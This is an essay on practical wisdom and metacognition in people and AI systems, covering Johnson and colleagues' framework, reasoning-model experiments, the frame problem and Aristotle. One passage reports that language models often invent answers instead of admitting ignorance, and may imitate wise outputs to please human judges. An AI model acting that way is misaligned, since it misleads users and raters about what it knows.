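Tacit knowledge looks much like what an experienced pattern recogniser remembers. Sternberg described it as conditions paired with the actions that suit them, much as Simon did. Sternberg's claim therefore goes beyond the recognition view only if people learn different amounts from the same experience and IQ does not account for the difference. Two officials with equal IQs and the same postings would then gain different amounts of tacit knowledge.

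Stanovich agrees that IQ tests miss important abilities but objects to calling those abilities "intelligence". He argues in Scientific American that doing so inflates the concept of intelligence, and with it the prestige of IQ, which people most closely associate with intelligence. Sternberg later also proposed a theory of wisdom, in which wise people use their knowledge for the common good by balancing their own interests against those of others and of society, in both the short and the long term.

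### Seven reasons why calculation may fail

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) apply several such theories of wisdom to AI. The group includes psychologists and computer scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio. Their paper is an opinion article that offers a framework, not new data. It treats wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot handle. The paper lists seven sources of intractability. It does not discuss vaccination, but a vaccination campaign could run into all seven.

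| Source of intractability | What it means | How it might arise in a vaccination campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | The values at stake have no common scale | Protecting more children conflicts with respecting parents who refuse |
| Transformative outcomes | An outcome changes what people want | Villagers who help to run the campaign come to want control of their clinic |
| Radical uncertainty | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | A rumour spreads that no planner had imagined |
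| Chaos | Results depend heavily on small differences at the start | One family's bad experience on the first day sets off a boycott |
| Changing processes | The process behind the data changes over time | Trust falls after an election, so last year's records mislead |
| Unfamiliar situations | The case is far outside past experience | A new vaccine needs colder storage than any earlier one |
| Infeasible computation | The best answer exists but takes too long to find | Planners must schedule hundreds of clinics and vehicles |

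This list is wider than Knight's uncertainty, which is about missing probabilities. A planner who knew every probability would still not know how to weigh children's health against parents' wishes, or whether to judge a plan by what people want now or what they will want afterwards. Raw ability should at least help with infeasible computation.

### Managing one's own strategies

Johnson and colleagues divide wisdom into two levels. One level consists of object-level strategies, which produce possible solutions to a problem. Some are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst-case scenario". Another is narrative thinking, in which a person uses causes and analogies to build a story about the situation and where it might lead. Others are formal procedures, such as a doctor's risk-scoring algorithm.

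The difficulty is that people have many such strategies, and these often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice on occasion. A person therefore also needs metacognitive strategies to manage the others, and Johnson and colleagues give them three jobs:

- **Seeking inputs.** Even a simple strategy needs information. A political consultant who imagines how his candidate might lose has to check whether he knows the relevant facts.
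- **Resolving conflicts.** When strategies give different advice, someone has to choose. A doctor may have to decide between trusting her own judgement and trusting an expert.
- **Monitoring outcomes.** A strategy can stop working when conditions change. A mother who usually tells her quarrelling children to compromise should think again if one of them is exploiting the other.

Johnson and colleagues use the term "perspectival metacognition" for six skills that help with these jobs. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways events could unfold, and context adaptability means identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others. The other three are seeking other people's perspectives, deferring to their expertise and balancing their conflicting interests. Checking a sum is also metacognition, but it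 is not perspectival because the sum has one right answer and no competing points of view.

Their best example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. She shows intellectual humility by recognising this, and realises that her usual strategies may not fit. She then seeks another perspective from a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. Before accepting his view, she uses context adaptability to ask whether anything unusual about this patient makes his expertise less relevant. Finally, she defers to his view despite her seniority.

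Daphne is an invented character, and a defender of the recognition view could describe her differently. She might have learned over the years that it is a good idea to seek a second opinion when symptoms are puzzling and a colleague is well informed. To decide between the descriptions, researchers would need to compare doctors who have equal medical knowledge but differ in how readily they consult others. If the doctors who consult more readily were also quicker to notice their limits outside medicine, a general skill would be the better explanation. If they showed this habit only in cardiology, it would look more like recognition.

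### Why AI systems may lack this skill

Johnson and colleagues think that perspectival metacognition is the current weak link in AI. They grant that language models have some metacognition, since models can classify maths problems by the procedure that solves them and some can decide when to stop searching for an answer. But models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they struggle to assess their own goals, their capabilities and the strength of their evidence. The studies that Johnson and colleagues cite for these failings date from 2024 and 2025, so they describe the models of that time better than later ones.

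They trace the weakness partly to training, which usually rewards a model's output and not the reasoning behind it. An output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons, so a model trained this way might often imitate a wise person's decisions without being wise. Not everyone accepts this contrast. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the claim in its title, and simulated wisdom could be defended in a similar way. The difference matters in practice if the imitation fails in new situations, where people most need judgement.

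As one remedy, Johnson and colleagues propose training a model in two steps, first to identify when a strategy such as intellectual humility is appropriate and then to carry it out. Alternatively, developers could ask the model to state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only when both are right. Either way, they could judge the model against what a wise human would do.

They doubt this will be enough. They suspect that human metacognition is mainly a product of evolution, while people learn most object-level strategies from experience. They suggest that training may never bring current models up to a person's level of metacognition, just as a squirrel would never learn to talk however much language it heard. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Within each step, later layers of the network do not feed back to earlier ones, and the model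 does not explicitly plan ahead.

This argument is weaker for models that reason at length. Every word such a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can revisit and reject an earlier step in its reasoning, even though nothing flows backwards while it computes a single word. Johnson and colleagues themselves note that models show some planning, for instance when they rhyme. The squirrel comparison also assumes that metacognition depends on something innate, an assumption they offer only as a starting point.

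If Johnson and colleagues are right, designers will have to change how they build the systems. The researchers suggest checkpoints where a system reassesses its answer if its confidence falls too low. A separate controller could choose among strategies, or an auditor trained to find faults could examine each answer. Other ideas include labelling sources by their reliability, having the system describe its reasoning to users, making several systems debate, and setting aside time for a system to review its past work. These ideas are sketches, and the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* lists working with industry to develop computational models of human wisdom among the next steps.

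*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly argues that language models lack "governed reasoning" rather than intelligence. It proposes that before acting, a system should ask whether the action affects anyone besides the user and whether it can undo the action. It also calls for a persistent memory of past failures. This would matter to the vaccination planner too, because an official can hardly learn from failed campaigns they have forgotten.

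### Is choosing a strategy recognition at a higher level?

A defender of the recognition view can argue that metacognition is just recognition at a higher level. A person first recognises what kind of situation she is in and then recognises which strategy suits it. Johnson and colleagues' own definition of context adaptability, identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others, is very close to this. There is also a threat of regress, because if choosing a strategy always required another strategy, nobody could ever start. At some point the person has to respond to the situation directly, and she probably does so by recognising it.

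An experiment on language models gives this argument some support. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with "thinking" versions that had further training in step-by-step reasoning. They sorted the sentences in the thinking models' reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that made it take that step. They then ran both models together, with the base model writing the answer. When the two predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the thinking model's internal state to choose which kind of step to push the base model towards.

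On three sets of maths problems, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models when the thinking model had been trained purely by reinforcement learning. The researchers intervened on only about 5–12% of tokens. With one 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. In two of the models, picking the kind of reasoning step at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The hybrid closed only about 11% of the gap when the thinking model's training had included imitation of worked demonstrations. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

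Both sides can cite this result. As in Stanovich's distinction, a base model can have the necessary steps and still fail to use them at the right time. But the thinking models learned the timing from ordinary rewards for correct answers, and the researchers extracted it as a classifier, which is a form of pattern recognition. This counts against the idea that choosing when to use a strategy always requires a new architecture. However, the classifier is less simple than it looks, because it reads the internal state of a complete thinking model that has processed everything written so far. The tests were also all in mathematics, where none of the steps involves balancing people's interests.

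Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, studied reasoning on both well-structured problems and less tidy, ill-structured ones. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. For a direct comparison, people and 15 of the models attempted the same 30 problems. The models used every element that people used, but they managed their reasoning differently. On ill-structured problems, people tracked their goals and their own limits slightly more than on well-structured ones, while models tracked both less. Models also checked their work much less on ill-structured problems, while people checked theirs about as much on both kinds.

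This suggests that reasoning training teaches models to check themselves mostly where an answer can be verified, which is the gap that Johnson and colleagues' view predicts. The comparison is limited, however, because GPT-4.1 labelled the elements and people thinking aloud leave many steps unsaid. More self-awareness also did not mean better answers, since people showed more of it when they went wrong, sometimes by saying that they were bad at that type of problem. The fire officer, by contrast, noticed his confusion and knew what to do about it.

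Li and colleagues then worked out which order of steps was associated with correct answers for each type of problem, and gave the models that order as instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the competing positions, generate possible resolutions and trace the consequences of each. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas. The five weakest gained almost nothing on ill-structured problems and lost 3.6 points overall.

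The strong models resemble the people who solve Levesque's problem once someone tells them to consider every possibility. But the guidance came with a label for the type of problem, so the models did not have to recognise it themselves. On problems with no verifiable answer, a response counted as accurate if GPT-4.1 approved it after comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a weak test of wisdom. The experiment also tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger systems may need less guidance.

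### Attempts to train wise reasoning

Researchers have already built some of what Johnson and colleagues recommend. *Meta-R1* (2025) adds a separate module that assesses a problem's difficulty, selects a strategy, monitors the reasoning and decides when to stop. It reports gains of up to 27.3% over other methods while using less than a third as many tokens as the unmodified models. *ThinkWise* (2026) instead trains models on 38,000 verifiable problems involving images, mostly in mathematics and science, to teach them when to reason at length and when to answer briefly.

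*MIRAGE* (2026) comes closer to perspective seeking, at least in name. A selector chooses which of 20 perspectives a language model should apply to a question, and a majority vote among the model's resulting answers decides the final one. The selector earns reward for correct answers and for using few perspectives. After training, it relied most on the algebraic and probabilistic ones. These are problem-solving methods rather than different people's viewpoints, so the selector did not learn to balance a minister's interests against a village's.

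All three systems learn or show their skill on questions with known answers. Perspectival metacognition is for questions without known answers, so it is hard to reward. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from tests of wise reasoning in people, in which participants reflect on a social dilemma and human raters score their reasoning. Developers could write new versions for AI systems and use other models as raters if their scores agree with human raters' scores. This would reward the reasoning as well as the result, but it would also make the raters' idea of wisdom the standard.

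The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) concludes that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, and finds conflicting evidence on whether prompting them to reflect helps. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) presents a training method, and *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates humility in AI agents faced with conflicting information.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a structured conversation with a language model can increase people's general intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. Psychologists have usually found this hard to do, although humility about a particular issue changes more easily. If the effect lasts and changes what people decide, it will support the claim that this part of judgement can be taught.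 The result would not show that the language model has the skill, because the researchers designed the structure of the conversation.

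## The view that formal reasoning cannot supply its own frame

A humbler planner may be readier to ask what she has overlooked, but she still has to work out what it is. Some philosophers, biologists and management scholars think that no formal procedure could do this for her. A formal procedure, such as a logical proof, a probability calculation or a computer program, works on elements that someone has already picked out, and on this view it cannot pick them out itself. Defenders of the view have five main arguments, some of which, if sound, would apply to human brains as well as machines.

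### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a problem while using logic to describe actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. Under one rule, an object has a given colour after someone paints it that colour. Under another, an object is in a given place after someone moves it there. Someone paints the object blue, then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the two rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

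The obvious repair is to add rules called frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. Most actions leave most things unchanged, so a program with 100 actions and 500 properties would need almost 50,000 of these rules. A neater solution would be one default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Under this rule, a program would conclude that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but would withdraw that conclusion if it learned that the object had landed in a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because it never lets new information cancel an earlier conclusion. Researchers spent years building logics that allow this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have more or less solved the problem in this technical form.

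The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the puzzle pointed to a deeper one. In his 1984 story, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

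Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything a reasoner knows could turn out to be relevant to what it is doing.
2. A reasoner that knows a great deal cannot examine all of it every time it acts.
3. Any limit that a designer sets in advance may exclude the fact that matters.

Fodor concluded that there is a fundamental barrier to explaining computationally how people form beliefs. Not everyone accepts that this has much to do with the frame problem McCarthy and Hayes described. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the broader objections that now share the name as only superficially related to the original.

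Fodor was surely right that nobody can list in advance what might matter. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, what matters depends on its task. If it is making tea, it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning, it can now reach the shelf underneath. But a reasoner does not therefore have to examine everything. A search engine can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second, because it has indexed them. Fodor's defenders reply that the mystery is how a reasoner would know to look up bananas and mandolins. Simon's noticing and evoking mechanism is a partial answer, since it lets features of the situation bring the relevant facts to mind.

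Such a mechanism will miss things, as people do. Novice chess players often fail to foresee the consequences of a move, even though they know all the rules needed to work them out. Fodor objected that pointing to human limits does not explain how people decide where to stop. That is true, but those limits do lower the standard that an explanation has to meet. Since people plainly don't find everything that matters, a theory of human thought only has to explain how they find enough of it.

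Language models make possible a reply that was not available when Fodor first made his argument. The designers of rule-based programs had to write down that a spoon in a cup moves when the cup does, but a language model picks up a great many such regularities from text without anyone listing them. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for helping language models reason about actions, sorts the mistakes they still make into kinds that closely match old problems in AI. Sometimes the models failed to track the objects an action affected, and sometimes they missed an indirect effect or a precondition. Newer models have since overtaken DeepSeek-V3, the best performer, and occasional mistakes of this kind are much less serious than a robot never leaving the doorstep.

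If Fodor's argument were that no finite system can find what is relevant, it would apply to brains too, and it would be wrong because people routinely find what is relevant. He could avoid this by limiting the conclusion to systems that draw inferences from stored, sentence-like facts. The argument would then no longer rule out brains, or machines that work in some other way.

### Dreyfus on skill without rules

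The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, denied that skilled people usually work from rules at all, even unconscious ones. An experienced driver slows down for a wet bend without representing the speed, the road surface and a rule that connects them. Dreyfus called this skilled coping, and he drew on Martin Heidegger's philosophy to describe it. He also argued that a program working from rules could not do the same:

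1. To know which features of a situation matter, the program has to recognise the context.
2. It can recognise the context only from features, and which of these matter depends on a broader context.
3. It therefore has to recognise the broader context too, and faces "a regress of contexts".
4. Skilled people do not get stuck in this way, so they do not rely on such rules.

An AI researcher might hope that the regress ends in a context so broad that it never changes. Dreyfus answered that classical AI programs had succeeded only in small worlds such as chess, where the designers knew beforehand everything that could matter. This was a fair criticism of those programs. The report's planner could never have written rules for every district, let alone rules for recognising which district's rules applied.

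The argument is weaker against systems that learn, because a trained neural network does not consult a list of rules for identifying contexts. But Dreyfus did not approve of every alternative to rules. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and Dreyfus said that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", since they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience shapes stable patterns of activity, called attractors, and the brain settles into one of them when it meets a new situation.

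Freeman's attractors seem much like pattern recognition. They sort situations by the response each calls for, they come from experience, and they work without anyone looking up a rule. Klein's fire commanders, who acted on the first workable idea and rarely compared options, fit this description well. Dreyfus's argument therefore counts mainly against the claim that abstract reasoning explains skill, and is compatible with the claim that recognition explains most of it.

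Dreyfus, like Simon, has more difficulty explaining how people handle unfamiliar situations. He held that people's background familiarity with how things behave lets them step back and work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not explain how they do this, which is what a planner who has never run a campaign in a district with power cuts needs to know.

Dreyfus's argument does not count against brains, because he denied that they work from represented rules. For the same reason, it cannot rule out machines in general. If Freeman was right about how brains avoid the regress, a machine organised in a similar way could avoid it too. A language model already does something Brooks's robots could not, because it treats a word differently depending on the surrounding text. This may not be what Dreyfus meant by changing significance, since he was thinking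 of a body dealing with things, and a language model deals with descriptions of them.

### States that nobody listed

The next argument comes from decision theory. Savage's theory can be used to choose an act only after someone has listed the possible acts and states of the world. If a possibility is missing from someone's list because it has never occurred to her, economists call this unawareness.

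1. A decider can calculate only with the states on her list.
2. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each state by how strongly that state predicted the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.
3. A state with no probability therefore never gains any, whatever the evidence.

Suppose the vaccination planner wants to know why families are missing appointments. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they do not know the date and a 40% chance that the clinic is too far away. The actual cause, which she has not thought of, is a rumour that the vaccine is harmful. Then she learns that almost nobody came from the street next to the clinic, where every household had received a reminder. The figures are invented.

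| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this evidence if the explanation is true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families do not know the date | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 75% |
| The clinic is too far away | 40% | 1% | 0.4% | 25% |
| A rumour has frightened them (not on her list) | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 1.6%, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The evidence points strongly to the rumour, yet the planner becomes more confident that families do not know the date, even though her arithmetic is correct. If she had given the rumour even a 1% chance and reduced the other probabilities in proportion, this observation would have raised it to about 36%. A second, independent observation of the same kind would have raised it to about 97%.

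She could protect herself by adding a row for "something else". But to update that row, she would need to know how likely the evidence is if the cause is something else, and she cannot know this without some idea of what that cause is. The row also doesn't help her decide what to do about the problem.

The total of 1.6% is more useful because it means that this evidence was very unlikely under her two explanations together, which gives her a reason to doubt the list. Statisticians call this kind of test model checking. It can show that the list fits badly, much as the fire officer could tell that the heat and the quiet did not go together, but it does not identify a rumour as the missing explanation. It also does not always give a warning, because an incomplete list may fit the evidence well until the omitted state occurs.

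Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule called "reverse Bayesianism", which Felin and Holweg liken to their own view. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, she gives it some probability and keeps the probabilities of the old ones in the same ratio to one another. If the planner hears of the rumour and gives it 40%, the other two explanations share the remaining 60% in their existing ratio of three to one, which makes 45% and 15%. The rule determines how she divides the 60%, but both the idea of the rumour and the 40% have to come from her own judgement.

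Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, extends the argument to all quantitative work. Fauriat works at the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, and his article synthesizes other people's work without new data. He discloses that a language model, Anthropic's Claude, generated the prose under his direction. He distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: variability that the analyst treats as irreducible, ignorance that more data could reduce, and "ontological" uncertainty about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories at all. He argues that what an analyst leaves out does not widen the error bars, because "it does not appear at all". His example is financial risk models before 2008, which left out the scenario of mortgages failing together across distant regions rather than assigning it a wide range of probabilities.

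Fauriat argues that a procedure for checking frames would have its own finite list of things to check, so it could leave things out too. He concludes that no reasoning system can audit its own frame from within. That is too strong if it means that a system can never notice anything wrong, since model checking, which he approves of, sometimes works. The claim is more defensible if it means only that no procedure can guarantee to find every omission. But a ministry does not need a guarantee, since a checklist covering transport, storage and trust would have caught the missing refrigerators, even though it would miss other things.

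Many machine-learning researchers would say that this problem belongs to an older kind of AI, and that systems which learn their own representations avoid it. Fauriat answers that the frame has only moved to the training data, the architecture and the quantity that training optimises. He is right that every such system has limits, but they may be much wider than a planner's. Frightened parents and vaccine rumours appear in many reports and news stories, so a model trained on that text is probably familiar with a possibility missing from her list. She may still have to ask the model the right question, and experiments are needed to find out what models notice without a prompt.

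A frame can also be corrected from outside. According to Fauriat, someone with a different point of view may tell the reasoner what it has missed, or the reasoner may discover it by exploring. A nurse could mention the rumour to the planner, or the planner could spend a morning in the waiting room. An AI system that can talk to people and run tests could be corrected in both ways. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that AI systems should learn what is relevant by interacting with an environment, but this proposal is untested. Exploration is limited for any reasoner, because its existing frame influences where it looks and some experiments are too dangerous to try.

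A system must also be able to use the correction. A language model can start reasoning about the rumour as soon as somebody mentions it, but a statistical model with two fixed explanations cannot use the news until a person adds a third.

The arithmetic is the same for everyone, so this argument counts equally against a brain that only updated probabilities over a fixed list. Fauriat says his point covers both human and automated reasoners. People do add possibilities to their lists, so they must do something besides updating, but the argument doesn't establish what. When the nurse's remark reminds the planner of a rumour in another district, the additional process may be simple recognition.

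### Theories that go beyond the data

Felin and Holweg offer a more ambitious account of where new possibilities come from. They observe that psychologists usually treat a mismatch between belief and evidence as a bias. They call the mismatch "data-belief asymmetry" and argue that it is sometimes how new knowledge begins:

1. People sometimes believe more than their evidence supports, and they act on the belief to find or create new evidence.
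2. An AI system that predicts from past data has no way to do this.
3. Important decisions under uncertainty often depend on evidence that nobody has yet looked for, so prediction from past data is not enough to make them.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people could not fly either. Lord Kelvin declared that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. When Samuel Langley's attempts failed in front of large crowds in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew that December.

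Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville asked why earlier attempts had failed, and studied the records of people such as Lilienthal. They divided the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes and angles. The tests gave them the data they needed, which had not existed before, and showed that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high.

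LeConte and the Wrights framed the problem of flight differently. Both studied birds, but LeConte compared their weights, while the brothers watched how they positioned their wings in a turn. More data on bird weights would not have helped anyone build an aeroplane.

The Wright brothers example is less convincing as evidence that the brothers had to believe more than the data supported. In the published debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the management scholar Karim Lakhani points out that the Wrights built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. Langley believed in flight too, so belief alone cannot explain why the brothers succeeded and he did not. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose the example "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance which unusual beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time.

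A cautious Bayesian could also have built the wind tunnel. Suppose she thought success had only a 5% chance, the work would cost 1 unit, and success would be worth 100. The expected return would be 5 units, so the attempt would be worth making even though she expected it to fail. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how likely a person is to act on it, but people also act on beliefs they consider improbable when the possible gain is large enough. She could not, however, have derived the division into lift, propulsion and steering from this calculation, so the objection leaves that part of their argument intact.

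Felipe Csaszar, who also took part in the debate in Chatterji and colleagues, objects that people, too, learn only from past experience. Felin replies with a thought experiment, developed with Holweg, about a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Felin says the model would output that Galileo's theory is wrong. He adds that real models trained only on text from before a given date, such as 1913, reproduce the dominant beliefs of that time, but he reports no test results for them. The thought experiment is also unfair to the model in that most scholars in 1633 would have given the same answer, so it distinguishes the model from Galileo but not from people in general.

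Felin has a better point about recombination. Lakhani holds that most innovation combines existing ideas in new ways, and that AI can do this faster and on a larger scale than people. But the number of possible combinations is astronomical and most of them are useless, so something has to single out the few worth trying. Csaszar would have the system generate a vast number of options and evaluate them, as chess programs do. He accepts that this requires a clear measure of success, which business strategy mostly lacks, and he wants researchers to develop one. He and Felin therefore disagree partly about whether anyone can measure how good a strategy is before it has played out.

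The introductory essay to the same journal issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sets out four levels of strategic reasoning. At the lower three, a manager forecasts what will happen if a trend continues, estimates the effect of a familiar action, or uses analogies with other firms to work out what an untried action would do. At the top level, she builds a new causal model that makes a desired outcome possible, as the Wrights did. The essay leaves open, as an empirical question, whether AI will come to perform such tasks by reasoning about causes or by some other means.

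If nothing that learns from the past could go beyond it, the Wrights' brains could not have done so either. Felin and Holweg avoid this conclusion by arguing that people do not start from data alone. They quote the philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought that the human mind is naturally adapted to imagining correct theories of some kinds. That may be true, but evolution presumably produced this ability through long trial and error, and nothing in their argument shows that engineers could not build a similar ability into a machine.

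### Is finding relevance computable?

One reason might be that people are alive. Felin and Holweg hold that all organisms solve problems by looking ahead, and they refer readers to the biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture how living things find what is relevant:

1. An algorithm can start only when someone has defined the problem in symbols.
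2. An organism lives in a world that comes without such a definition, so it must first pick out what matters to it.
3. No complete set of rules can describe this picking out, because the organism and its surroundings keep changing each other.

Some proponents of this view conclude that thinking is not fundamentally computation. They find the ability to frame problems in every organism, including bacteria, and trace it to the way living things maintain themselves. For example, sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium has to keep itself going, while nothing matters to a calculator in this way.

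Every program needs a formal definition of its task, but that task need not be the problem its user cares about. A language model's designers completely define its formal task, which is to predict the next token. In carrying out that task, the model can still turn a rambling account of a failing campaign into a list of possible problems. The formal definition does not determine how well it does this.

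The claim about rules also proves less than it seems to. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers nevertheless have tools that answer the question for many of the programs they write, and nobody has shown that people can answer it in every case either. Similarly, even if no set of rules for relevance is complete, some programs may still find what matters as often as an experienced planner does. To rule out such programs, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that no algorithm can match people's actual, imperfect success, which is much harder than showing that no set of rules is complete.

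If the argument by Jaeger and colleagues is sound, it counts against the theory that brains are computers, as they intend, and not against brains' ability to find what matters. They then need to explain what living cells do that a computer could not imitate closely enough to produce the same behaviour. If a detailed simulation of a planner's brain produced a question about refrigeration whenever she asked one, the argument would set no limit on how well machines can frame problems. Jaeger and colleagues could still object that the simulation is not alive and that nothing matters to it. That may be true, but the objection concerns what is at stake for the system, and it would apply even if the system's questions were as good as hers.

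## The view that practical wisdom needs values and responsibility

Even if a machine asked every question about refrigeration and rumours that an experienced planner would ask, someone would still have to decide how much it matters if parents feel pressed into accepting the vaccine, or whether reaching a few remote villages justifies delaying the campaign elsewhere. Some philosophers hold that judgement includes deciding what to want, and that no amount of inference can settle this. They can appeal to David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do. For example, the planner's records might show that pressure raises uptake by ten percentage points, but they cannot show whether that gain justifies the pressure.

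### Aristotle on craft, cleverness and character

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines practical wisdom as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". By human goods he means whatever makes a life go well as a whole, not only health or strength.

Aristotle separates practical wisdom from theoretical knowledge, which concerns things that cannot be otherwise and that people can prove from first principles. People deliberate about what they can change, not about the angles of a triangle, and to do so they need to know particulars. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light.

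Practical wisdom also differs from craft. A craftsman works to make a product separate from the work itself, whereas good action is its own goal. Aristotle tests the difference by considering deliberate mistakes. A carpenter who makes a crooked table on purpose may be a better carpenter than one who can't help it, but someone who knowingly treats people badly is not wiser than someone who does so by accident.

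Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one sets. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but a clever person with a bad goal has only what Aristotle calls smartness. An official who met her uptake target by posting police at the clinic door might be clever in this sense.

Aristotle observed that young people can become good mathematicians but not, it seems, practically wise. Mathematics works by abstraction, while practical wisdom needs a familiarity with particulars that only time gives. This is a very early version of the claim that someone can reason very well in the abstract and still judge badly. People who think pattern recognition is enough can accept most of this, because Aristotle compares seeing what to do with seeing that a figure is a triangle, and says that experience has given older people "an eye". But he denies that good deliberation is the same as skill at quick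 conjecture, since conjecture involves no reasoning and people deliberate slowly. His account of deliberation fits a ministry planning a campaign much better than it fits Klein's fire commanders.

Aristotle's argument about character is harder to reconcile with the recognition view. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and he thinks only a good person sees that premise correctly. Pleasure and pain distort beliefs about what to do, though not beliefs about triangles, and a person whom they have ruined no longer sees what she should aim at. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* describes the virtues, as he understood them, as complex rational, emotional and social skills, so he did not mean that feeling replaces thought.

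It is less clear whether practical wisdom itself chooses the ends. Aristotle writes that virtue makes people aim at the right mark and practical wisdom makes them take the right means. That suggests a minister with decent aims could leave the choice of means to a machine. Elsewhere he seems to say that practical wisdom grasps the end as well, and scholars have long disagreed about how to reconcile the passages. In practice, the two tasks look hard to separate anyway. Protecting children is a decent aim, but whoever chooses the means will still have to decide whether a campaign that overrides their parents is a way of protecting them.

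### Prediction and payoffs

Economists have a narrower version of this view, which still separates facts from values but does not require good character. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat recent progress in AI as an improvement in prediction. They use "judgment" to mean the process of determining payoffs, or how good or bad each act would be in each state of the world.

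In an invented example, a bank must decide whether to block or allow a card payment. A missed fraud costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. If the chance of fraud is p, allowing the payment has an expected cost of 9p, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The bank should block when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p exceeds 0.1. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

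Suppose the customer is abroad with only one card, so a false alarm leaves her without a bed for the night, a loss of 6. The threshold rises to 6/15, or 0.4. A payment with a 20% chance of fraud falls between the two thresholds.

| Cost of a missed fraud | Cost of a false alarm | Block if the chance of fraud exceeds | Expected cost of blocking at 20% | Expected cost of allowing at 20% | Better act at 20% |
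|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.8 | Block |
| 9 | 6 | 40% | 4.8 | 1.8 | Allow |

The prediction is the same in both rows, but the bank should act differently in each. Making the fraud detector more accurate would not settle whether a stranded customer counts as a loss of 1 or 6.

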